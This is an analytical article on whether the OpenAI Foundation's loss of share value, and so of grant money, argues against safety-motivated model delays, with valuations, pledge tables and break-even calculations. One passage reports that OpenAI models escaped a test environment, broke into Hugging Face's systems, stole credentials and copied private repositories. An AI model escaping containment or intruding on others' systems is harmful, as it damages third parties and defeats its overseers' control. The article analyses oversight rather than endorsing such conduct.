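# Forgone charitable value as an argument against safety-motivated delays at OpenAI

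## The OpenAI Foundation, its shares and its power to delay a model

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the American for-profit artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. Nearly all of the foundation's wealth is in shares of the company. Both have the same stated mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

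The OpenAI Foundation makes grants for disease research and other causes, and a committee of its board can delay an AI model on safety grounds. A delay may reduce the company's sales and the value of the foundation's shares in it, leaving the foundation with less to give away. The claim that a delay therefore harms the charity can be called the forgone-grants argument. Its strength depends first on what the foundation owns and what it has the power to stop.

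### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began as a charity without owners. Its founders registered it in Delaware on December 8, 2015 as a non-stock corporation (OpenAI, *Certificate of Incorporation*, 2015), so it had no shares that anyone could buy or collect dividends on. Such a charity has beneficiaries rather than shareholders. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, and under Delaware law the state's attorney general represents them (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

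According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to fund research and products on a larger scale, and kept control of it. Investors could earn profits only up to a cap, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. When the restructuring closed, OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the caps then in force or the size of the nonprofit's direct stake. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of advocates and a former OpenAI employee critical of the change, cites a 2023 press report that put the stake at about 2%. If that is right, the nonprofit's financial interest before 2025 depended mostly on the remote chance of enormous profits, and an ordinary fall in the company's value would hardly have affected it.

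OpenAI's first plan to replace this arrangement, from December 2024, would have left the nonprofit as a grantmaker with no control over the business. OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025 after the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened, and completed a different restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public benefit. The restructuring removed the profit caps and gave the foundation ordinary shares. Both attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions set out in a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) and a statement of no objection from Delaware (together, "the state agreements").

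### Shares for money, shares for control

The foundation came out of the restructuring with two holdings that are easy to confuse. The more valuable one is a block of ordinary shares, the same type of stock that employees and outside investors own, so its value rises and falls with theirs. At closing, the block was worth about $130 billion and made up 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%.

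The foundation also holds all of the company's Class N common stock, which is the source of its control. This stock gives the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the board can remove them at any time. The company must get the foundation's written approval for certain major steps, including changing the company's stated public benefit, selling the business or a material part of its assets, issuing more Class N stock, and amending the certificate of incorporation (the company's legally binding founding document) in a way that singles out the Class N holder for worse treatment.

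Under the California memorandum, the foundation keeps this control as long as it holds Class N stock. The memorandum does not require it to hold a minimum number of ordinary shares, so it could apparently sell all of them and still choose the company's board. A fall in the share price would not affect its right to appoint directors either. A delay could therefore reduce the money the foundation has for grants, but not its legal power to steer the company.

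The two holdings are connected in one way, because the foundation's ordinary shares help it block other stockholders from dismissing directors. Not For Private Gain found that the company's certificate lets those stockholders dismiss directors too, but only by a two-thirds vote, and they may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the threshold is two-thirds of all shares, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for dismissal if the foundation held 26%, or about 86% if it held 22%. Either would be hard to reach, but a director who backed an expensive delay would still have some reason to consider the risk of dismissal, and the foundation has some reason beyond money to keep its ordinary shares.

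Only the foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock. It must give the California Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control of the company or to an amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights.

### What the stake is worth

OpenAI is not listed on a stock exchange, so its shares have no daily price. The published values come from funding rounds and the foundation's own accounts, and they soon go out of date.

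The most detailed figures are in a tax filing that became public in December 2026, when The New York Times obtained it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's report. On December 31, 2025, the foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and about $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, for a total of about $167 billion. That made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. It had started 2025 with about $14 million on hand. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the same year-end values and reports that the foundation's grants that year totaled about $41 million across more than 200 organizations.

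The rights to further shares are presumably the foundation's warrant, which entitles it to additional stock if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above that mark, the more stock the foundation gets. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares are at stake. Not For Private Gain objected that such a trigger rewards speed when caution might serve the public better.

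Since the date of that filing the foundation's percentage has very probably fallen while the value of its shares has gone up. On March 31, 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a funding round of $122 billion at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, meaning the value of the whole company with the new money included. Without the new money the company was worth $730 billion. If the new investors received newly issued shares at that price, and the foundation bought none, its 26% shrank in the ratio of 730 to 852:

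26% × 730 ÷ 852 ≈ 22.3%

The OpenAI Foundation's 22.3% stake is worth about $190 billion at a company valuation of $852 billion. A 26% stake at $730 billion is worth the same amount, because selling new shares at a fair price reduces an existing holder's percentage but not the value of its holding. The stake's value rose from $130 billion to $190 billion because investors put a higher price on the company.

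The 22.3% is an estimate that assumes the March round was the only source of new shares. Any stock the company issued to employees or used to pay for acquisitions would lower the percentage. The certificate of incorporation does not settle the figure, because it lists the shares the company is authorized to issue, which can be far more than it has issued. Donovan, writing for a company-formation firm in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, took from it a total of about 23.4 billion authorized shares, 17.87 billion of them common and the rest preferred. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, which roughly fits the estimate.

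A stock market listing would bring firmer numbers. In June 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had submitted a confidential S-1, the registration document that American regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, but had not decided on the timing (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). The public version of an S-1 normally states how many shares exist and how many each large holder owns. It would also have to describe the rights attached to each class of stock. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's Class N powers will survive a listing. The approval rights in the California memorandum offer some protection, since the company cannot cut back the Class N rights in its certificate without the foundation's consent, but the foundation could give that consent.

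Nearly all of this wealth is on paper. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* points out that much of that figure is equity in the business, not cash available for grants. To spend on the scale its assets suggest, and to meet pledges that begin with a $25 billion commitment, the foundation will eventually have to sell shares at whatever price they then fetch.

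### The committee that can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) mainly holds the power to delay a model. The state agreements require it to remain a committee of the foundation's board and not move to the company. It oversees and reviews how OpenAI handles safety and security when developing and deploying models. The California memorandum also called for a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

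The SSC can require the company to take measures against a risk, including halting a model's release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The thresholds in OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, are levels of dangerous capability, for instance in cyberattacks or biology, at which the company has committed to having certain safeguards in place.

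That clause matters a good deal for the forgone-grants argument because halting a model that has passed the thresholds is left to the committee's judgment, which cost can influence. When a model fails a threshold, the decision is in effect already set by the policy, and there is little room for anyone to bring up the share price.

It is less clear how far the power extends beyond releases. A safety-motivated delay can also mean pausing a model's training, but the state agreements expressly mention only halting releases. An order to stop training would have to rest on the general right to approve safety and security actions. The contract behind that right is not public, and neither is the board resolution of September 15, 2024 that first set out the SSC's authority. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI has not publicly explained what counts as a safety and security matter, so outsiders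 do not know what the SSC can veto in practice. The foundation must give the California Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the SSC, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend all of the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the information its directors receive, including any additional information on safety and security. At the restructuring, every other foundation director, including the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, also became a director of the company. The state agreements required a second foundation-only director within a year, but according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not designated one by September 2026.

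Besides the SSC, the company's management and its board can each delay a model. On safety and security issues, the board's directors must consider only the mission. If they refused a delay that the foundation thought necessary, the foundation could use its Class N stock to replace them. But the SSC is the only body on the foundation's side that can impose a halt on the company without replacing anyone.

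### The charity on both sides of the decision

OpenAI's leaders deliberately gave the nonprofit both control of the company and a large share of its equity. Six weeks before the restructuring closed, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, announced in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit would keep control and receive a stake worth more than $100 billion, so that its resources would grow as the company grew. On the day of closing, he repeated in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the better the company does, the more the foundation's shares are worth and the more philanthropic work they can fund.

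The forgone-grants argument reverses this reasoning. At a stake of $190 billion, each one percent fall in the company's share price reduces the foundation's assets by $1.9 billion, more than forty times what it gave away in all of 2025. The foundation's directors can order a delay through the SSC, and if the delay lowers the share price, the foundation loses money. This raises the question of whether the directors may count that loss as a harm to the charity when they decide whether to delay a model.

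## How a delay could reduce the foundation's grants

The forgone-grants argument starts from a decision about one AI model and ends with a claim about what a charity's directors owe the public. It has five steps:

1. A safety-motivated delay lowers the value of OpenAI Group PBC.
2. The OpenAI Foundation's shares in the company lose value in the same proportion.
3. The foundation therefore has less money for future grants.
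4. With smaller grants, the foundation does less for its mission.
5. The foundation's directors should therefore count the loss as a cost of the delay.

Suppose the foundation owns 22.3% of a company worth $852 billion, as estimated from the March 2026 funding round, and a delay reduces the company's value by 5%. The company would lose $42.6 billion in value, and the foundation's share of that loss would be about $9.5 billion. If the foundation gave away 5% of its assets each year, its grants would shrink by about $475 million a year. This is the same loss expressed as yearly income, so adding the two figures would count it twice. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, but Not For Private Gain points out that the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend far less.

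Investors have since valued OpenAI more highly. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported in November that the company had received the first part of a new funding round at a $1.25 trillion valuation. At that valuation, a stake of about 22% is worth roughly $275 billion, and a 5% fall would cost the foundation nearly $14 billion. The example uses the March figures because OpenAI announced them itself and the November round was still open.

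### The argument at its strongest

The argument is stronger when it treats the foundation's grants as part of the mission, rather than treating the money as an end in itself. The foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", OpenAI's term for technical work that increases AI's benefits and reduces its risks. A patient who dies because a treatment arrived too late is as much a part of humanity as the victim of an AI accident, so directors who ignored the patient would be leaving out some of the people they are supposed to serve.

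Defenders of the argument can add that if OpenAI pauses and a less careful developer does not, the pause may only change who builds the dangerous model first. The foundation would lose influence as well as money, because its power to halt a release covers only OpenAI's models.

The point about competition is serious, but it concerns risk, not the share price. If a rival is about to release a similar model anyway, a delay at OpenAI prevents less harm. Directors can allow for that when they estimate the benefit of the delay, and could do so even if the foundation owned no shares. The point also depends on the rival being less careful than OpenAI. In the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Not For Private Gain concludes that in some circumstances the mission might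 require OpenAI not to compete. Once the risk from rivals is counted separately, only the value of the grants is left of the forgone-grants argument.

### Who has made the argument

Taylor has said that growth will fund philanthropy, and OpenAI writes that its structure "directly links" the foundation's resources to the company's long-term value. These statements don't mention delays, and OpenAI's leaders have not publicly argued that a delay would reduce the foundation's grants.

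Not For Private Gain gave the clearest warning, writing that the incentive created by the foundation's warrant "might bias the SSC's determinations regarding model deployment". The group did not accuse any director of being biased in this way.

In 2026, Taylor testified in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI. Asked about safety researchers, Taylor said that the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety, and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objected that this description ignores the foundation's duty to oversee the company. Directors who think of the foundation mainly as a grantmaker are also more likely to judge a delay by its effect on the grants.

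No director appears to have publicly cited forgone grants as a reason against a delay. Altman, a foundation director, said close to the opposite in August 2026, after OpenAI had paused training of its Astra model. He said that getting AI safety right matters more than any company's momentum, according to 杨's article *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* ("OpenAI continues to pause frontier model training") on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified that the committee had formally requested two delays and received no pushback.

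None of this is much evidence of what the directors consider in private. The SSC does not publish its deliberations, and Altman was speaking a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed a serious security incident, when any other answer would have looked reckless.

### Whether a delay lowers the company's value

A company's value depends on the profits investors expect from it, and investors value later profits less than earlier ones. A delay can cause the company to earn profits later or lose them for good.

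Postponing profits would, by itself, lower OpenAI's value only slightly. If investors discount future profits at 10% a year, pushing all of OpenAI's profits back by three months lowers its value by about 2.4%, and pushing them back by about six and a half months lowers it by 5%. At a discount rate of 20%, which may suit a risky company better, a delay of just under three and a half months would lower it by 5%. These figures probably overstate the cost of holding back one model, since the company can keep selling its existing ones.

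A delay is more likely to cause a lasting loss if customers switch to a rival and stay there, or if important researchers leave. For the public, however, much of that loss is a transfer. A business that switches from OpenAI to Anthropic still gets AI services, but the foundation's share of the profit goes to Anthropic's shareholders instead.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 provides some evidence of how a safety delay affects an AI company's value, though nobody appears to have isolated the effect. In August OpenAI paused some work on Astra and postponed its wider release because of the model's hacking abilities, according to *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026). Later that month, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported a pause in training the company's most advanced models. At the end of September OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped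 the October launch of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after worrying results in safety tests (Geo News, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, 2026).

Over the same months, investors offered higher valuations. The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round* described early talks in September about a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more. By November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said was almost 50% above the March valuation (EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026)).

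The price might have risen further without the delays, so the rise does not prove that they cost the foundation nothing. Ehsan (2026) noted in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* that the company had first sought $1.4 trillion. If the delays explained the whole $150 billion gap, they cost the foundation about $33 billion. But a seller's opening price is a poor guide to what buyers would have paid, and other developments could have affected the price. Deutscher reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was 77% higher than a year earlier, and that its growth had picked up after the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The evidence is compatible with a cost of tens of billions of dollars or with no cost.

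A delay can also protect the company's value by preventing an accident. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company resumed its hacking tests three days later.

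The incident was one of the reasons for the long pause in August. A short stop in June might have prevented both the attack and much of the later delay. If so, it would also have cost shareholders less. Anyone who counts forgone grants as a reason not to delay should also count the grants that would be lost because of an accident.

### From the share price to the grants

The foundation's ordinary shares lose value in proportion to the share price, but the warrant, which pays out only if the price rises more than tenfold, can fall by a larger percentage. Suppose the share price would have reached eleven times its starting level by the deadline without a delay, and the delay causes a lasting loss of 10%. The price would then end at 9.9 times its starting level, and the warrant would pay nothing. If a 5% fall in the share price reduced the $26.8 billion of share rights in the foundation's tax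 filing by 5% to 10%, the foundation would lose $1.3 billion to $2.7 billion on top of the $9.5 billion.

A delay that only postpones growth harms the warrant much less. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 16.6% a year. If the company lost three months of growth to a delay, it would need to grow about 16.9% a year in the remaining time.

The stronger incentive comes from the warrant's lopsided payoff, which keeps growing above the tenfold mark but is zero anywhere below it. A gamble that could make OpenAI either enormously valuable or worthless might therefore raise the value of the warrant while lowering the value of the ordinary shares. This gives some support to the concern in Not For Private Gain that the warrant rewards speed.

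Lower share values reduce grants only if they limit what the foundation can spend, and at present they do not. After losing $9.5 billion, the foundation would still own about $180 billion of shares, seven times its $25 billion commitment. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year, and it could still do so. The loss would affect grants beyond those it has promised so far, which may not be made for many years.

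For now, the foundation lacks cash more than wealth. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued in a 2024 interview that the nonprofit needed a large, steady stream of cash, not just equity it could not sell for years. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, which would make its shares easier to sell. A delay that postponed the listing could therefore hold up grants even if the shares kept their value. 杨 suggested that the August pause might affect OpenAI's plans to list.

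By contrast, a temporary fall in the share price does not hurt an owner who waits for the recovery, unless the company sells new shares while the price is low. OpenAI pays for its expansion partly by selling new shares, and Deutscher cites a report that it has committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centers. If OpenAI needed to raise $100 billion and sold shares when the existing company was worth $852 billion, the foundation's stake would shrink from 22.3% to about 20.0%. If it had to sell after a 20% fall, the stake would shrink to about 19.4%. Even if the share price later recovered completely, the foundation would end up about 2.6%, or $5 billion, poorer than if OpenAI had sold the shares before the fall.

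A delay would most plausibly reduce the foundation's grants if it were long and the company were running short of cash. A reduction is much less plausible if the pause is brief and investors are eager to buy shares.

### What the lost grants would have achieved

A foundation that loses 5% of its assets can cut its least promising projects first. The charitable value lost is the good that the last few billion dollars would have done, which may be much less per dollar than the foundation's average.

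Wiblin doubted that money alone could do much to steer AI. Wiblin said that foundations trying to influence its development find it hard to give away more than a few billion dollars, because few useful projects outside the AI companies can use that much money. The guest, Rose Chan Loui, who heads a center on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, agreed that the nonprofit's position inside OpenAI mattered more than its grants and that money could hardly make up for losing that position.

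They were discussing OpenAI's abandoned plan to end the nonprofit's control and compensate it with a stake in the company. Their reasoning also applies to a smaller trade. If the foundation lets a risky release go ahead to protect the value of its shares, it gives up one use of its control in return for money.

The doubt is weaker for health grants. Drug trials are expensive, and research into common diseases could probably use far more money than AI safety can. A defender of the forgone-grants argument would do best to base it on medical research.

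Safety grants and a delay both aim to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, so directors can ask whether an extra $9.5 billion of grants, spent some years from now, would reduce that risk by more than delaying this particular model. The grants might also be less useful than they look. Not For Private Gain warned that OpenAI could be biased against funding research that finds risks in its own models, because the findings might cost the company money.

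### Setting the loss against the harm

The comparison needs two quantities:

Public value of the lost grants = stake × fall in company value × public benefit per grant dollar

Public value of the risk reduction = fall in the probability of harm × size of the harm

The delay is worth the lost grants if the reduction in the probability of harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, is greater than the value of those grants. The smallest reduction in probability that justifies the delay is therefore the value of the lost grants divided by the size of the harm.

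In the worked example, the foundation holds a 22.3% stake in an $852 billion company, and a lasting 5% fall in the company's value reduces that stake by $9.5 billion. If each grant dollar does one dollar's worth of good and the accident would do $1 trillion of harm, the delay breaks even when it lowers the probability of the accident by $9.5 billion ÷ $1 trillion, or 0.95 percentage points. A reduction from 3% to 2% would therefore be just enough to justify the lost grants.

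The result changes a great deal with the size of the harm and the quality of the grants:

| Size of the harm | Break-even point if a grant dollar does $1 of good | Break-even point if a grant dollar does $10 of good |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 9.5 percentage points | 95 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| $10 trillion | 0.095 | 0.95 |
| $100 trillion (somewhat less than a year of world output) | 0.0095 | 0.095 |

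The break-even point is proportional to the loss, so a 1% fall in the company's value would divide every figure in the table by five, and a 20% fall would multiply it by four. At the November valuation, every figure would be almost 50% higher.

The forgone-grants argument can hold on these numbers. If the worst plausible accident would do $100 billion of harm and each dollar of grants does ten dollars' worth of good, a delay would be worth it only if it prevented a near-certain accident. If the harm would be $100 trillion, reducing the risk by one in a thousand outweighs even excellent grants.

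The same comparison can be made in lives. Suppose, very optimistically for such large sums, that the foundation's health grants save one life for every $10,000. Then $9.5 billion would save 950,000 people. If an AI-assisted pandemic would kill 20 million people, a delay would have to reduce its probability by 4.75 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation. For a catastrophe that would kill everyone, a reduction of about 0.012 percentage points would be enough.

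The case for a delay therefore depends largely on whether it reduces the risk or only postpones it. A company that holds a model back for three months and then releases it unchanged has probably gained very little safety. According to 杨, OpenAI moved researchers and computing power to alignment (getting models to act as people intend) and to monitoring during the August pause. That kind of work could make a delay worthwhile.

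Nobody can measure such small changes in the probability of a catastrophe. Directors can get a banker's estimate of what a delay will cost, but for the risk they have only experts' estimates, which may differ by a factor of a hundred. The directors could easily give the financial figure more weight because it is less uncertain.

The comparison also leaves out what people lose by not having the new model, such as help with medical research or with defending computers against attack. This loss could be larger than the loss of grants. It bears directly on whether AI benefits humanity, and directors can weigh it without considering the share price.

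If lost grants are a reason against a safety delay, they are also a reason against hiring more safety staff and offering ChatGPT free to people who cannot pay, since both reduce profits. By the same reasoning, they are a reason for doing anything lucrative. Directors who accept the principle have to apply it to all of these decisions or explain why safety delays are different.

### Harm to people who own no shares

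Protecting OpenAI's share price would not necessarily protect the public from a dangerous release, because shareholders lose money only when the harm comes back to the company through lawsuits, fines, lost customers or new regulation. Their losses are also capped, because a share cannot be worth less than zero. If an $852 billion company caused $10 trillion of harm and went bankrupt, its shareholders would lose an amount equal to 8.5% of the damage, and the foundation's share of that loss would equal 1.9% of the damage.

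The attack on Hugging Face was a much smaller case of the same problem. *Not For Private Gain* recounts that OpenAI's models stole Hugging Face's internal credentials and copied several of its private code repositories. Hugging Face had to deal with that damage. The incident may have harmed OpenAI too, but OpenAI's valuation still rose by nearly half between March and November.

Investors and the public could favor different decisions about a delay. Suppose a delay costs 5% of the company's value, and an accident would destroy 30% of that value and do $10 trillion of harm to the public. An investor who cared only about the share price would want the delay if it made the accident at least 17 percentage points less likely (5 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.17). If the foundation's grants do a dollar of good per dollar, the break-even reduction for the public is below 0.1 percentage points.

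A delay that made the accident one percentage point less likely would fall between those two thresholds. It would cost shareholders $42.6 billion and spare them an expected loss of $2.6 billion, leaving them about $40 billion worse off. The foundation's share of that net loss would be about $9 billion. The public, whom the foundation exists to benefit, would avoid an expected $100 billion of harm.

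## Grant pledges as pressure against slowing down

When the shares a charity holds fall in price, it can quietly give less unless it has publicly promised a fixed sum. If it has, it must sell more shares to raise the same money, spread the payments over more years, or break its promise. This gives its directors a more pressing reason to protect the share price than the prospect of unspecified grants decades away. The OpenAI Foundation has made several promises of this kind since 2025.

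### What the foundation has promised

The largest pledge came on October 28, 2025, when Taylor announced that the foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, noted that the commitment had no time frame, and OpenAI declined to give one to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. In June 2026, Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the foundation's AI resilience program, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* only that the foundation expects to invest the money "in the years ahead".

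The March 2026 pledge does have a deadline. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor wrote that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programs. That sum includes early spending toward the $25 billion pledge, so the two overlap.

The oldest and smallest pledge is the People-First AI Fund, which gives unrestricted grants to community nonprofits. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported that 208 organizations shared the first awards. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) reported that a second fund of $50 million went to 163 organizations, including legal aid offices, arts groups and local newsrooms. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) lists the other sums the foundation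 had announced by June.

| Date | Purpose | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | First People-First AI Fund | $50 million | $40.5 million awarded in December 2025, $9.5 million in June 2026 |
| October 2025 | Health and AI resilience | $25 billion | No deadline |
| March 2026 | All program areas | At least $1 billion | Within about a year |
| April 2026 | Life sciences, with a focus on Alzheimer's disease | $100 million | First grants of the program |
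| Spring 2026 | Jobs and "economic futures" | $250 million | Initial commitment |
| June 2026 | AI resilience | More than $130 million | Still being finalized in June |
| October 2026 | Second People-First AI Fund | $50 million | Recipients named October 1 |

### What it has paid

For most of its history the charity gave away very little. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018, when it still ran the research itself, to $3.3 million in 2019, the year it set up the for-profit subsidiary. It reported $7.6 million in grants on its tax filing for 2024. In 2025 it gave roughly $41 million, almost all of it in the first round of the People-First AI Fund.

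The foundation's giving rose sharply in 2026. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* ("OpenAI's nonprofit foundation reaches $167 billion in assets, becoming the largest charity in the United States"), a Chinese news item relaying an earlier report. The approved total is about what the foundation said it would invest by March 2027, but it has yet to pay out a large part of it.

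### Which promises are binding

The foundation worded the $25 billion and $1 billion pledges as expectations or goals, and neither names a recipient who could sue for the money. The state agreements don't make the pledges binding. Not For Private Gain goes through those agreements term by term, and none of the terms it describes sets a total for grants or a yearly minimum. The foundation could take thirty years to spend the $25 billion without obviously breaching any obligation.

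A signed grant agreement is different, because a named recipient may be able to enforce it. Some of the $1 billion approved in 2026 is probably binding, but how much depends on the contracts, which are not public. Funders often pay large research grants in installments and make later ones conditional on progress, which leaves them some room to stop.

The foundation's firmest obligation is the money it has approved but not yet paid, which is less than $1 billion. It has also pledged $25 billion, but its main reason to keep that pledge is to protect its reputation.

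### How a promise could become pressure

The foundation had little cash, so to pay out hundreds of millions in 2026 it must have sold shares, borrowed, or received money from someone else, perhaps the company. If it keeps selling shares to meet its pledges, each sale gives it a reason to want a high share price that day. A director who knows a large sale is due in the spring might not want the company to announce a delay the winter before.

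Multi-year grants make this worse. Suppose the foundation promises a research institute $20 million a year for five years to test an Alzheimer's drug. By the second year the institute has hired scientists and enrolled patients, and withdrawing the money would waste much of what the foundation has already spent. The foundation would lose little by trimming a program it has not started, but it would have to keep paying for this one no matter how many shares it had to sell.

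People also come to depend on the money. In August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation was hiring for more than 20 positions, including a head of grant operations to build systems for grantmaking "at a new scale in philanthropy". Staff who have designed a program will naturally argue for its budget. They have no formal say over releases, but the directors they report to do. Adam D'Angelo and Paul Nakasone sit on both the SSC and the foundation's full board, so they could hear about the needs of an Alzheimer's program and the risks of a new model in the same week.

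So far the recipients look like a weak source of pressure. The first People-First awards averaged about $195,000 and the second about $307,000, and a food bank or a local newsroom has no influence over when OpenAI releases a model. The money has not silenced critics either. PICO California, a community organizing network that belongs to the critical coalition Eyes on OpenAI, was selected for a $450,000 grant. Its director told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant came with no advocacy restrictions beyond the standard ones for charities, and that the network would stay in the coalition and keep urging the foundation to give more.

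That last demand is common among the foundation's critics. Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation, a California grantmaker, called the first awards "an embarrassingly small amount of money". Not For Private Gain calls for faster grantmaking because OpenAI's leaders expect AGI soon. Both complaints are reasonable, but a foundation that gave away ten times as much could unintentionally add to the pressure against slowing down, because it would have many more pledges to meet when the SSC next considered a delay.

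### The size of the charity as a defense

OpenAI's leaders also have a reputational stake in the value of the shares, because they have used the charity's wealth to justify the restructuring. A jury heard that justification in Musk v. Altman. Elon Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the founding mission for money, and asked for damages to fund OpenAI's charitable work.

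Altman testified on May 12, 2026, that OpenAI had created, "through a ton of hard work, this extremely large charity" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He was answering the charge that he had betrayed the nonprofit's original purpose, and he treated the charity's size as evidence that he had not. The judge later dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but OpenAI can still use the same defense whenever regulators or the public ask what they gained from the restructuring.

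A leader who has defended himself in this way may find it embarrassing to make a decision that shrinks the charity. But Altman's testimony doesn't show that he would avoid a delay for that reason. He was defending what OpenAI had built, and nobody had asked him how he would weigh a delay against the foundation's wealth.

Taylor's description of the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" was fair as an answer about research staff, and Not For Private Gain accepts that the nonprofit is not designed to do safety research. His statement that the company "ensures safety" is more troubling, because the SSC, which can overrule the company on a release, belongs to the nonprofit.

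### Whether the pledges are large enough to matter

The foundation's spending is tiny compared with its wealth. At the March 2026 valuation its stake was worth about $190 billion, so $1 billion a year is about 0.5% of it. The company's value would have to fall enormously before the foundation could not afford its pledges:

| Fall in the company's value | Value of the stake | Part of the stake needed to pay $25 billion |
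|---|---|---|
| None | $190 billion | 13% |
| 5% | $180 billion | 14% |
| 20% | $152 billion | 16% |
| 50% | $95 billion | 26% |
| 80% | $38 billion | 66% |
| 90% | $19 billion | More than all of it |

The table leaves out the warrant and assumes that the foundation can sell at the stated price. A very large sale would push the price down, but the foundation has set no deadline for the $25 billion and could sell gradually. Over ten years it would need to sell $2.5 billion a year, which is about 1.3% of the present stake, or about 1.4% if the price fell 5%.

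The numbers don't support the reputational argument any better. Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world’s richest charities. Now what?* (2026) put the Gates Foundation's assets at $77.6 billion. OpenAI's share price would have to fall by about 59% before the OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth less than that. Altman could still call the OpenAI Foundation an extremely large charity after any delay OpenAI has publicly considered.

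A cash shortage is more realistic. If a safety crisis frightened off buyers for several months, the foundation might be unable to sell shares at an acceptable price when its grant payments fell due. But it has less than $1 billion of approved grants left to pay, and it could probably borrow that much by offering shares worth many times more as security. The foundation could also keep a year or two of grant money in cash, as many charities do.

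The pressure will grow if the foundation expands its giving. If it spent 5% of its stake each year, it would pay out about $9.5 billion annually, and five years of commitments at that rate would total $47.5 billion. The company would have to lose three-quarters of its value before the foundation's shares could not cover those commitments, so a delay would still be unlikely to make the foundation default. But borrowing enough to get through a bad year would be much harder.

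Directors who worry about forgone grants have larger threats to consider than a delay. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% equity stake, and has not said whether its own stake would come from new shares or from existing ones, including the foundation's. If the foundation had to supply the full 5%, it would lose shares worth $42.6 billion at the March valuation, more than a fifth of its holding. That is about four and a half times what it would lose from a delay that lowered the share price by 5%.

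### A public charity with no minimum payout

The foundation can spend so little because, despite its name, it is a public charity under American tax law, and the 5% payout rule applies only to private foundations.

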